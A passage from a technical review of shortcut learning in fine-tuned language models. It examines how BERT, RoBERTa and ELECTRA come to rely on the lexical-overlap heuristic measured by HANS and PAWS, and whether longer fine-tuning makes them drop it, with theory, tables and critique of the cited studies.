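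In the long run, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction of the max-margin solution if some set of weights can classify the data perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The max-margin solution is the smallest set of weights that makes $yf$ at least 1 on every example. In the two-feature case, the weights must satisfy $w_c + 3w_s \geq 1$ for the ordinary examples and $w_c - 3w_s \geq 1$ for the counterexamples. Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \geq 1$, so the smallest solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, which uses only the core feature.

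The shortcut shrinks only relative to the core. Its weight settles at $\ln 9/6$, or about 0.37, rather than returning to zero, because at that value the effects of the ordinary examples and the counterexamples on it cancel. The core's weight keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of time, so the shortcut's contribution takes about 100,000 units of time to fall to a tenth of the core's. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proves that, for this kind of data, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core's shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, and more slowly the more closely the shortcut tracks the label. A model can therefore stop making errors on counterexamples and still give the shortcut some weight long afterward.

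If we remove the counterexamples, so that the shortcut always equals $3y$, every example pushes the two weights up in the ratio 3 to 1 at every step. The shortcut therefore always supplies nine-tenths of the score. The max-margin solution ($w_s = 0.3$, $w_c = 0.1$) has the same ratio. More training makes the model more confident but doesn't change which feature it relies on, so it misclassifies counterexamples at test time however long it has trained.

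This simple model therefore allows a shortcut to be learned early and dropped later, as Bandel and colleagues describe, or never dropped. The outcome depends on whether the training data contain counterexamples and on how long training lasts.

### What the linear case leaves out

The model above has only two features, so it can fit the counterexamples only by using the core feature. A real network can also memorise them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a linear model on almost the same data, but with the shortcut multiplied by 10 and 298 features of random noise added. The model trained on 1,000 examples, about 100 of them counterexamples, and reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On new data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, it scored below 40%, and it was still worse than chance after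 50,000 passes over the training data.

The model had learned to recognise the training counterexamples by their noise. Suppose its weights on the noise features are the sum of the noise vectors of the 100 counterexamples, each multiplied by its label. Each counterexample's own vector then adds about 298 to its score on the correct side, while the other 99 add a random amount of around 170 in either direction. An ordinary example gets only the random part, and the shortcut gives it enough margin to stay on the correct side. Puli and colleagues proved that, with enough noise features, a large enough shortcut and few enough counterexamples, the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut more than on the core feature. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues still holds, but the max-margin solution is different here.

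The larger version of BERT has 336 million parameters, and MNLI has only 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, so the model may get those exceptions right during training without learning any grammar from them. The exceptions also make up less than 0.1% of all MNLI pairs. They are much rarer than the counterexamples in the two-feature case, so they have less effect on the weights.

The linear case also treats both features as numbers that the model can read directly, which hides a distinction made in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily the model can extract it from the input. The factor of 3 in the example stands for availability. Hermann and colleagues generated data with two hidden features, made one more available by scaling it up, and compared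 the trained network with the statistically best classifier. Networks often relied more on the more available feature even when it was less predictive. In one series of tests, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large.

Linear models showed little of this bias. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function produced it, and more layers made it stronger. So the slow timing of gradient descent may not be the only reason a deep network favors the shortcut. But these experiments used small networks and synthetic data, so they don't directly show how available word overlap or syntax is to BERT.

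Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple functions of the input before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. What counts as simple depends on the network's starting point, which in fine-tuning is the pretrained model. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks trained on images with two equally predictive features typically came to represent the one that was easier to decode linearly before training.

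Some direct evidence suggests that the timing effect carries over to nonlinear networks. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports a test on images of digits and of objects, with an added spurious cue. In the control set, the cue was right and wrong equally often. The other set contained the same examples but repeated those where the cue was right until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on this second set relied on the cue more. Repeating examples doesn't change the max-margin solution, so the difference must come from the path that gradient descent takes.

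### The first steps of fine-tuning

An experiment with a planted cue is the closest match in BERT to the two-feature case. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) put a number in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI pairs, using 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They made four versions of the data, in which the number matched the true label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of those pairs. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on each version and tested it repeatedly on two sets of sentence pairs, one with every number right and one with every number wrong.

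Early in training, accuracy rose to 100% on the first set and fell almost to 0% on the second. The effect was stronger when the number had been right more often. The two-feature model predicts this, because the shortcut's initial push is proportional to the share of examples it fits minus the share it gets wrong. After one pass over 5,000 examples, the fine-tuned model was not yet confident in these answers. It gave most of its chosen labels a probability of about 0.4, slightly above the one-third expected from guessing among three labels. However, a number in a fixed place is about as simple as a cue can be, so word overlap might take longer to learn.

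In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used more natural cues. They built pairs of reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, where one version has a shortcut and the other requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. They produced the paraphrases by translating text from English into German, then Chinese, and back into English.

In the first dataset, the shortcut is to match the question word to the type of answer it asks for. The question "When did Luther graduate?" comes with a passage that gives the dates he entered university and received his master's degree. To choose the right date, the model has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about entering university, so the model can answer by finding the only date in the passage. In the second dataset, the shortcut is to match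 words in the question to words in the passage. The harder version gives the answer sentence only as a paraphrase, and the shortcut version also includes the original sentence.

To compare how hard the two skills are to learn, Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on the shortcut and paraphrase versions of the data. They scored its answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of a predicted answer match those of the correct one. On the question-word data, BERT reached 90% F1 on its training set after 250 steps for the shortcut version and 350 for the paraphrase version. The researchers also disabled some of the units in BERT's last hidden layer to see how many each skill needed. BERT could reach 91% F1 with 96 units on the shortcut questions but needed 384 on the paraphrase questions.

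Part of this difference could arise because the shortcut version of the first dataset leaves out sentences, which makes the passages shorter and leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. But BERT also learned the shortcut version of the second dataset faster and with fewer units, even though that version has one more sentence than the harder one. The unit counts don't show how large a network the skill requires, because the lower layers kept all their units and the test only limited how much information reached the output.

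A model that learns one skill faster in isolation won't necessarily learn it first when both are available. Lai and colleagues therefore also trained BERT and BiDAF, an older reading model, on mixtures of shortcut and paraphrase questions and tracked the scores on each. In every case, the score on shortcut questions rose much faster in the first few epochs, widening the gap between the two scores. How the scores changed after that depended partly on the share of shortcut questions. When 10% of the training questions had the shortcut, BiDAF's gap on the question-word data peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24. When 90% had it, the score on paraphrase questions stayed roughly flat for the next 800 steps. BERT also learned individual questions in this order. In one word-matching example, it could answer the shortcut version by step 380 but the paraphrase version only by step 630.

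The later decline of three points is consistent with the model learning the harder skill second, but it is small, so it is much weaker evidence for a switch than the initial rise is for learning the shortcut first. The hard questions also differ from true counterexamples, which would make the question-word rule reliably wrong. When the passage contains two dates, the rule leaves the model to guess between them.

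Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for shortcuts in single words. For each word $w$ and label $y$ they computed the local mutual information,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\cdot\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

which is high for words that are frequent and that appear with one label more often than chance would predict. The top 5% were mostly negations, numbers, punctuation and function words such as "do" and "is". They then used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. In 25.3% of MNLI training examples, the word that contributed most to BERT's prediction was in that top 5%. For at least one of the three most important words, the figure was 66.0%.

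Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because function words and punctuation make up so much of any English sentence that a word picked at random would often be in the top 5% too. Du and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model can learn to depend on such a cue. They added a double quotation mark to 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI and to no others, then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On a test set where every hypothesis had the mark, the model always answered "entailment", even for contradictions and neutral pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was still 82%. The mark almost never appeared with another label in training, so this is close to the two-feature case without counterexamples.

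They also claim that models pick up shortcut words in the first few iterations. To test this, they split the MNLI training set into a "shortcut" half and a "hard" half, trained BERT on one half and then the other, and checked its validation accuracy ten times during the first pass. Accuracy rose while BERT trained on the shortcut half and fell when the hard half followed.

This experiment only weakly supports the claim about timing. The researchers classified examples as shortcut examples partly by whether the model focused on the same words after the first pass as at the end of training. The shortcut half therefore partly consisted of examples the model had settled on early, which is close to what the experiment was meant to show. The researchers also kept BERT's own weights fixed during the first pass and trained only the new classification layers. The results show how quickly a classifier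 learns from fixed pretrained vectors, but they are little evidence about the early steps of ordinary fine-tuning, in which all the weights change.

The planted-number experiment is the clearest evidence that BERT can rely on a cue before it learns the task. Lai and colleagues extend the finding to more realistic cues, but none of the three studies tracks the overlap heuristic from the start of fine-tuning.

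### Are the heuristics absent before fine-tuning?

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux studied the HANS heuristics by varying the number of fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT on 25, 100, 1,000, 8,000 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, using only entailments and contradictions. They trained each model for five passes over its data, in batches of 8. They then trained probes on the classification token's vector at layer 23 to tell whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, and compared the probes' accuracy on MNLI and HANS. They reasoned that if a model has come to depend on the heuristics, the probe should do better on MNLI, where the heuristics usually work.

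| Fine-tuning pairs | Supervised probe, MNLI | Supervised probe, HANS | Gap | Unsupervised probe, MNLI | Unsupervised probe, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 | -0.02 | just above 0.50 | just above 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | -0.08 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | -0.10 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

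The unsupervised probe is contrast-consistent search. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude from these figures that the heuristics are absent from the pretrained model, appear during fine-tuning, and grow with the size of the fine-tuning set.

The evidence that the pretrained vectors give MNLI no advantage over HANS is weak. Before fine-tuning, the supervised probe scored 0.59 on MNLI and 0.61 on HANS, against 0.50 for guessing. A probe that can barely distinguish entailment from contradiction can't reveal much about which cues favour either dataset. The 0.02 difference is also small compared with the variation between runs, whose scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 on MNLI with 25 fine-tuning pairs. The researchers recognised the problem and repeated the test on DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, where the probe scored 0.68 on MNLI and 0.70 on HANS. This is better evidence because DeBERTa's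 vectors contain more usable information and still give MNLI no advantage. But the small number of HANS templates may inflate the probe's HANS scores in both models.

The word "absent" is also ambiguous. A pretrained model hasn't been trained to label entailment, so it has no rule for doing so, and in that sense the heuristics could hardly be present. But it may already represent word overlap in a form that a classifier can learn to use very quickly. In the two-feature example, the shortcut starts with a weight of zero, but its values are three times as large as the core feature's from the beginning. The probe scores are evidence about the weight and don't show whether pretraining has given the shortcut this kind of head start.

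The claim about growth is only partly right. At layer 23, the supervised gap widened from 0.01 at 1,000 pairs to 0.15 at 8,000, then stayed about the same at 16,000 (0.14). That last doubling of the data still made the vectors more informative, improving the probe by 13 or 14 points on both datasets. At lower layers the gap kept growing, from 0.17 to 0.24 at layer 20 and from 0.17 to 0.27 at layer 21. The heuristics would therefore seem to be still spreading if measured at layer 21, but to have levelled off if measured at layer 23.

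The point at which the heuristics appear also depends on the probe. At 1,000 pairs, the supervised gap is close to zero, but the unsupervised gap is already 0.16. The unsupervised scores are not very stable, though. The MNLI average of 0.65 at 16,000 pairs comes from five runs that scored between 0.52 and 0.88, so the apparent fall from 0.70 is weak evidence of a real decline.

The gap also compares two different datasets, and one can be harder than the other for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The gap was negative at first, so zero is not a natural starting point. But another model, fine-tuned on 8,000 pairs from MNLI and 8,000 from HANS, gave supervised scores of 0.83 on both, so HANS is not inherently harder for this kind of probe. The gap of about 0.14 in the MNLI-only model therefore reflects something about what that model learned from MNLI.

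### Before and after few-shot fine-tuning

Testing a pretrained model on the task itself avoids some of the problems with probes. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) did this with the smaller BERT, using a fill-in-the-blank prompt answered with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Before fine-tuning, the model scored 57.5% on the HANS pairs that fit the heuristics and 53.1% on those that break them. After fine-tuning on 32 examples per label, it scored 98.3% on the pairs that fit and 3.3% on those that don't.

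Accuracy on MNLI rose only from 42.0% to 46.9% over the same period. So BERT began to answer "entailment" on almost every HANS pair when it had hardly begun to learn the task. With 16 examples per label, the result was much less consistent (73.2% against 34.4%, with standard deviations of around 15 points), which suggests that the change happens in this range and depends on which examples the model sees.

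Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Their comparison after fine-tuning is very clear, but the one before it has the same weakness as the BERT probe. Accuracy on HANS before fine-tuning averaged about 55%, which is not far above guessing, and a model that guesses shows no bias towards either answer.

RoBERTa is a better test case because it performs better before fine-tuning. In a 2021 study of few-shot fine-tuning, Utama and colleagues compared four models before and after training on 512 examples per label. They also tested paraphrase detection on PAWS and inference on the Scramble Test, which checks whether a model can tell "the woman is more cheerful than the man" from the same sentence with the nouns swapped. The PAWS figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies, all in percent.

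| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, larger | 51.1 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 54.8 | 51.8 → 29.6 | 64.7 → 50.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 48.2 → 74.4 | 58.1 → 49.9 | 41.5 → 26.9 | 56.4 → 48.5 |
| BERT, larger | 45.3 → 70.9 | 55.4 → 50.0 | 33.4 → 26.3 | 54.8 → 49.5 |
| BERT, smaller | 43.5 → 63.2 | 55.9 → 50.1 | 50.8 → 29.1 | 49.9 → 42.6 |

Fine-tuning improved every model's score on MNLI and lowered it on all three challenge sets. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so the larger RoBERTa, which scored 62.6% before fine-tuning, was not doing anything close to that. Even if it correctly answered every pair that fits the heuristics, it must also have correctly answered at least a quarter of the pairs that break them. Three other wordings of the prompt gave almost the same results, with HANS scores of about 62% before fine-tuning and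 between 52.7% and 56.0% after. These results are the best evidence that fine-tuning creates the reliance on overlap, at least for RoBERTa.

Utama and colleagues interpret the decline as a form of forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites useful behaviour from pretraining. If so, keeping the weights close to their pretrained values should help. They added a penalty on the distance between each weight $\theta_i$ and its pretrained value $\theta_i^*$:

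$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ rises during training so that the penalty matters less towards the end. With the larger RoBERTa, the penalty raised the score after fine-tuning from 54.8% to 60.2% on HANS and from 29.6% to 37.1% on PAWS, but lowered it by 1.6 points on MNLI. Freezing the lowest 18 of the 24 layers did slightly better on HANS (61.6%), but it lowered the MNLI score by almost 8 points and worsened the Scramble Test result.

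Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights improves accuracy on HANS, which supports the idea that this movement causes some of the model's errors there. The improvement doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge it needs, because the penalty would also help if it only slowed the growth of the shortcut's weight. The gain was largest with small training sets, of around 32 examples per label, and levelled off with more data.

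These models adopt the heuristic after about 100 examples, while the supervised probe of Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux detects no gap at 1,000. The different methods probably explain much of this difference. A prompted model can use its existing word predictions from the start, but Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux added a new classifier, which begins with random weights. When Utama and colleagues tested that kind of classifier with little data, its predictions on HANS were random and its results varied widely between samples. With more data, it moved directly from random predictions to predicting "entailment" for almost every pair with high overlap.

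Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned their model for five passes in batches of 8, which makes 625 updates on 1,000 pairs and 10,000 on 16,000 pairs. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Utama and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 passes, and on 512 per label for up to about ten. In both cases, accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the heuristics dropped in the earliest passes and stayed low. After the same number of updates, the model trained on the smaller set still did better on HANS overall.

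The two-feature example explains the lack of recovery. Samples this small usually contain at most one exception to the overlap rule, and the model can memorise a single exception. Training on such a sample repeatedly adds more updates in the same direction, and almost nothing in the data pushes the shortcut's weight back down.

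## The view that longer fine-tuning makes models drop the shortcut

The full MNLI training set has 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, so each pass through it pushes a model somewhat away from the rule. Bandel and colleagues tested whether enough passes make a model drop the rule. They fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference, ELECTRA on paraphrase detection and reading comprehension, and RoBERTa on all three tasks. ELECTRA is a relative of BERT that is pretrained to spot replaced words rather than fill in hidden ones.

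They ran each model six times with different random seeds, in most cases with two different learning rates, and took the median. They then compared the models after one epoch (one pass over the training data) and after six. These are the results for inference, in percent, with the HANS columns covering only the lexical-overlap pairs:

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS pairs that fit the heuristic | HANS pairs that break it | Average of the two | HEUR score |
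|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 50 → 53 | 93.7 → 18.5 |
| BERT, larger | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 59 → 75 | 63.5 → 14.6 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 55 → 87 | 89.7 → 21.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 91 → 96 | 18.4 → 4.2 |

(The published HEUR score of 4.2 for the larger RoBERTa looks like a slip, since its two accuracies differ by 7.2 points.)

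The HEUR score fell in every row, by about 50 points or more in three of the four. MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points over the same period. Anyone who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off may therefore end up with a model that still depends heavily on overlap. Six epochs may be too few, because *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that accuracy on MNLI's own exceptions levels off only around epoch 10.

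The models in the two columns probably differ in learning rate as well as in number of passes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, fell steadily to zero over the six epochs. The one-epoch models appear to be snapshots from those same runs, taken when the rate was still almost 90% of its peak. A model trained for only one epoch, with the rate falling to zero in that time, might score differently.

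### Dropping the shortcut without gaining the rule

A HEUR score can fall because the model gets better at pairs that break the heuristic or because it gets worse at pairs that fit it. Of the smaller BERT's 75-point fall, 40 points came from better accuracy on the pairs that break the heuristic and 35 from worse accuracy on the pairs that fit it. For the smaller RoBERTa, the figures were 67 and 1.

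The HEUR score is $p + q - 1$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of consistent and inconsistent pairs that a model labels "entailment". In the same terms,

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1 + p - q}{2}$$

The HEUR score depends on the sum of $p$ and $q$, and the average accuracy depends on their difference. A model drops the shortcut when the sum falls towards 1. It learns the linguistic rule, at least for the constructions in the test, when the difference rises towards 1, and either change can happen without the other.

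The smaller BERT after six epochs and the larger RoBERTa after one have almost the same HEUR score (18.5 and 18.4), but the BERT averages 53% on these pairs, close to guessing, while the RoBERTa averages 91%. After six epochs, the smaller BERT also has a slightly better HEUR score than the smaller RoBERTa, although the smaller RoBERTa gets 87% of the pairs right.

The smaller BERT largely dropped the shortcut without learning the rule. The larger BERT also learned part of the rule, and the smaller RoBERTa learned most of it. The larger RoBERTa learned the rule too, but mostly by the end of the first epoch, and five more epochs raised its average by only about 5 points. If it ever relied on overlap as heavily as the others, it did so too early to appear in these measurements.

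Bandel and colleagues also tested three smaller BERTs, and none of them learned the rule. The tiny version, with two layers and 4 million parameters, barely changed (99.7 to 94.9). The HEUR scores of the mini and medium versions fell to 28.4 and 37.1, but their average accuracies after six epochs were only about 50% and 52%. The published figures for these two models contain an error, because the listed changes add up only if the models' HANS scores at one of the two stages were put in each other's rows, but both models end up close to guessing either way.

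The evidence for the stronger claim, that longer training moves a model from the cue to grammar, therefore comes from the larger BERT and the two RoBERTas. For most of the BERTs, the results support only the weaker claim that longer training makes the model follow the cue less. Medians also don't show differences between runs, which can be large. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 runs of the smaller BERT that scored almost identically on MNLI but varied widely on HANS.

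### Paraphrases and questions

The effect was weaker in paraphrase detection. Here the training set was Quora Question Pairs and the test was PAWS.

| Model | Pairs that fit the heuristic | Pairs that break it | HEUR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, smaller | 93.7 → 90.1 | 9.3 → 21.9 | 84.4 → 68.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 95.0 → 94.8 | 19.0 → 23.9 | 76.0 → 70.9 |
| ELECTRA, small | 93.2 → 91.6 | 6.2 → 10.6 | 87.0 → 81.0 |
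| ELECTRA, base | 89.3 → 89.5 | 17.5 → 35.1 | 71.8 → 54.4 |
| ELECTRA, large | 98.4 → 93.7 | 23.9 → 42.0 | 74.5 → 51.7 |

Every HEUR score fell, but none fell below 50. The best model, the large ELECTRA, was right on 56.6% of the test pairs overall, less than the 72% it would have scored by never answering "paraphrase". The test has only 677 pairs, so the larger RoBERTa's five-point change could be partly due to chance.

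This is almost the reverse of what happened to the smaller BERT on HANS. These models kept most of the shortcut, but where they dropped it, they usually replaced it with something better. The large ELECTRA's average over the two groups of pairs rose from 61% to 68%, and the base version's average rose from 53% to 62%.

A shortage of exceptions doesn't obviously explain why paraphrases were harder. Zhang and colleagues counted about 200 pairs in Quora with exactly the same words but different meanings, not far below MNLI's 261 in a dataset of similar size. The word swaps in PAWS may be harder, or they may have little in common with the exceptions in Quora.

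HEUR scores hardly changed in reading comprehension. On the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, the scores of the three ELECTRA models went from 58.1 to 57.1, 37.1 to 35.9, and 18.1 to 18.8. Bandel and colleagues reply that the change came earlier, within the first epoch. Halfway through that epoch, the large ELECTRA already scored 89.2% on the standard SQuAD 2.0 questions, and its HEUR score fell by 3.7 points from then to the end of training. They conclude only that models "may adopt the heuristic at very early stage".

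That is possible, but a fall of 3.7 points on a test of 365 questions is within the margin of error and much smaller than the falls on HANS. The reply also includes no figures for the two smaller ELECTRAs, whose reliance on the shortcut could still have fallen a lot after one epoch.

The researchers also trained models to pick out the answer in the passage instead of just judging whether there was one. With longer training on this objective, the HEUR scores of the three ELECTRAs fell by 16.0, 5.4 and 8.7 points, while those of the two RoBERTas rose slightly, by 1.3 and 2.6. The paper describes "a constant improvement" from early to late models, which fits the inference and paraphrase results but not these answer-extraction results.

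### Model size

Model size mattered at least as much as training time. The larger RoBERTa did better on the overlap pairs after one epoch (91%) than the smaller one after six (87%). In question answerability, extra epochs changed almost nothing, but the HEUR score after one epoch was 58.1 for the small ELECTRA, 37.1 for the base version and 18.1 for the large one. All three got about 90% of the consistent questions right, so nearly all the difference came from the inconsistent ones, where accuracy rose with size from 31% to 54% to 71%.

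Bandel and colleagues stress that the benefit of size doesn't show up on standard test data. That is roughly true for inference and paraphrases once a model is as big as the smaller BERT, but for answerability, accuracy on the standard questions rose from 72% for the small ELECTRA to 90% for the large one. The large model may rely less on overlap on answerability just because it is much better at the task.

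Extra parameters also seem to help only past a certain point. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found no improvement on HANS between the tiny and medium BERTs. It also found, as Bandel and colleagues did, that better scores on HANS require longer fine-tuning. In the same paper, the smaller RoBERTa learns to generalise more consistently than the larger BERT, which has about three times as many parameters, so something about RoBERTa's pretraining probably matters more than its size.

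Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from improbable groups of examples, and that they already have this ability when pretraining ends. Pairs that break the overlap rule are such a group in MNLI, so a larger model would learn more from them.

To support this, they collected 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written after the models' pretraining. They used three sizes of GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, to rank the sentences by probability, and kept the most probable fifth and the least probable fifth. They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa could predict each word of a sentence from the words around it. The measure is a form of perplexity. For a sentence of $n$ words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its usual definition is

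$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid \text{all the other words})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 10 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Model | Probable sentences, smaller → larger | Improbable sentences, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 → 2.4 (4% lower) | 11.2 → 9.5 (15% lower) |
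| RoBERTa | 2.4 → 2.2 (8% lower) | 14.1 → 9.4 (33% lower) |

The larger models' advantage is greater on the improbable sentences, but perplexity can't go below 1, so a model already at 2.5 has little room to improve. The contrast is smaller in the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that masked-word training minimises. The larger model's loss is lower by about 4% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones for BERT, and by 10% and 15% for RoBERTa. The smallest models show no contrast, as the mini BERT's perplexity was 60% lower than the tiny BERT's on probable sentences and 58% lower on improbable ones.

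A bigger problem is that a pair can break the overlap rule without containing an improbable sentence. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" are both ordinary English, but the combination of complete overlap with a label other than entailment is rare in MNLI. A model could be very good at guessing the words of obscure Wikipedia articles and still ignore that combination. Bandel and colleagues say that they "speculate" about the source of the ability, and their experiment does not confirm their explanation.

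The explanation is also about size and doesn't account for the shortcut fading late in training. The two-feature example explains the delay better, because its exceptions come to dominate the weight updates only after the model fits everything else.

### Growth and decline as successive stages

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux found that BERT's reliance on the HANS heuristics grew with more fine-tuning data, which seems to contradict Bandel and colleagues. But the two studies cover very different amounts of training. In this table, an example that the model sees five times counts as five presentations.

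| Model | Different pairs | Passes | Presentations | Updates to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, largest sample | 16,000 | 5 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Bandel and colleagues, early | 392,702 | 1 | about 393,000 | about 12,300 |
| Bandel and colleagues, late | 392,702 | 6 | about 2.4 million | about 73,600 |

The most heavily trained model in the 2025 study saw only a fifth as many training examples, counting repeats, as Bandel and colleagues' models had seen after one epoch. The gap in updates is much smaller, because Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux used batches of 8 examples instead of 32. By either count, their experiment ended before the point at which Bandel and colleagues took their first measurement. Both findings could therefore be right if reliance on the heuristics grows over roughly the first 10,000 updates and declines at some point after that.

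This is an inference across two experiments, since no single run shows both the rise and the fall on the same scale. Both experiments used the larger BERT, but Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux used the version that distinguishes capitals from lower-case letters, and their model chose between two labels rather than three. They measured reliance by the probe gap for all three heuristics together, whereas the HEUR scores come from a model's own answers on lexical overlap.

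The number of exceptions could also explain the conflict, as it does for the few-shot results of Utama and colleagues. A sample of 16,000 pairs with no neutrals should contain at most about 16 exceptions, even if every exception in MNLI has the label "contradiction". If the model memorised those 16, it would have kept the shortcut however long it trained, and the number of presentations, 80,000, would not matter. Someone could test this by fine-tuning on the same 16,000 pairs for about 150 passes, which would match the number of presentations in six epochs of MNLI. If the model still followed the heuristics, having too few different exceptions would be the more likely cause.

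One result in *Generalization in NLI* suggests that the content of the data matters as well as the amount of training. The larger RoBERTa did well on both MNLI and HANS after training on a sample of "hard" pairs about a quarter the size of the full training set. When the researchers added biased pairs amounting to another 13%, the model no longer did well on HANS.

### Repetitions since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison, with early and late models on all three tasks, since 2024. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, come closest. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and on Quora, and saw accuracy on ordinary test data level off early while accuracy on the challenge pairs began to rise much later. At the end of training, their MNLI model gave these scores on four kinds of HANS pair that break a heuristic:

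| Construction | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor advised the president. → The president advised the doctor. | 86.7% |
| Noun inside a prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 73.5% |
| Clause after a verb like "believed" | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. → The tourists shouted. | 33.4% |
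| Main clause of an "if" sentence | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The actor ran. | 33.0% |

The first row differs sharply from the original HANS experiment, in which BERT got none of the swapped pairs right. But Bhaskar and colleagues picked these four constructions because their model did best on them, so the scores overstate how well it did on HANS as a whole. The right answer is also "non-entailment" every time, so a model could raise all four scores by giving that answer more often. Still, that would not easily explain why BERT did so much better on swapped nouns than on "if" sentences, which suggests that it learned some constructions and not others.

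Another measurement suggests that the model learned something new. At each checkpoint, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the network that came within 3 percentage points of the whole network's accuracy. The size of that part stayed about the same throughout training for ordinary MNLI pairs, but grew sharply for the challenge pairs as accuracy on them rose. If BERT had only stopped following the shortcut and started guessing, there would be no obvious reason for it to need more of the network.

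Their BERT did badly on paraphrases, as Bandel and colleagues' models had, reaching 91.2% on Quora but only 14.8% on the PAWS pairs that break the heuristic. They found similar patterns for inference in RoBERTa and GPT-2. GPT-2's accuracy on the entailment pairs fell slightly late in training, so part of its improvement on the other pairs may come from answering "non-entailment" more often.

After the usual three epochs, the smaller BERT still depends on the heuristics. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, averaged ten such runs and got 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, where the model answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. They say that training for more than ten epochs significantly improves accuracy on HANS, but they give no figures, so it isn't clear whether their model learned the rule or only dropped the shortcut.

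There appears to be no comparison of early and late fine-tuning for larger next-word models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes the effect of fine-tuning on performance outside the training distribution as still little understood. The nearest evidence comes from Singh, who fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on 10,000 MNLI pairs. Singh varied the share of pairs in which high overlap went with entailment and low overlap with non-entailment, but kept the length of training fixed at three epochs.

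When 99% of the training pairs fit this pattern, Llama scored 95.8% on test pairs that also fit it and 81.1% on a balanced test set. If half of the balanced set doesn't fit the pattern, and Llama does equally well on fitting pairs in both sets, it gets about 66% of the pairs that don't fit right. So Llama still relied on overlap after three epochs, but far less than BERT does on HANS. This may be partly because Singh counted any pair with above-median overlap as high-overlap, which makes overlap a much looser cue than it is in HANS.

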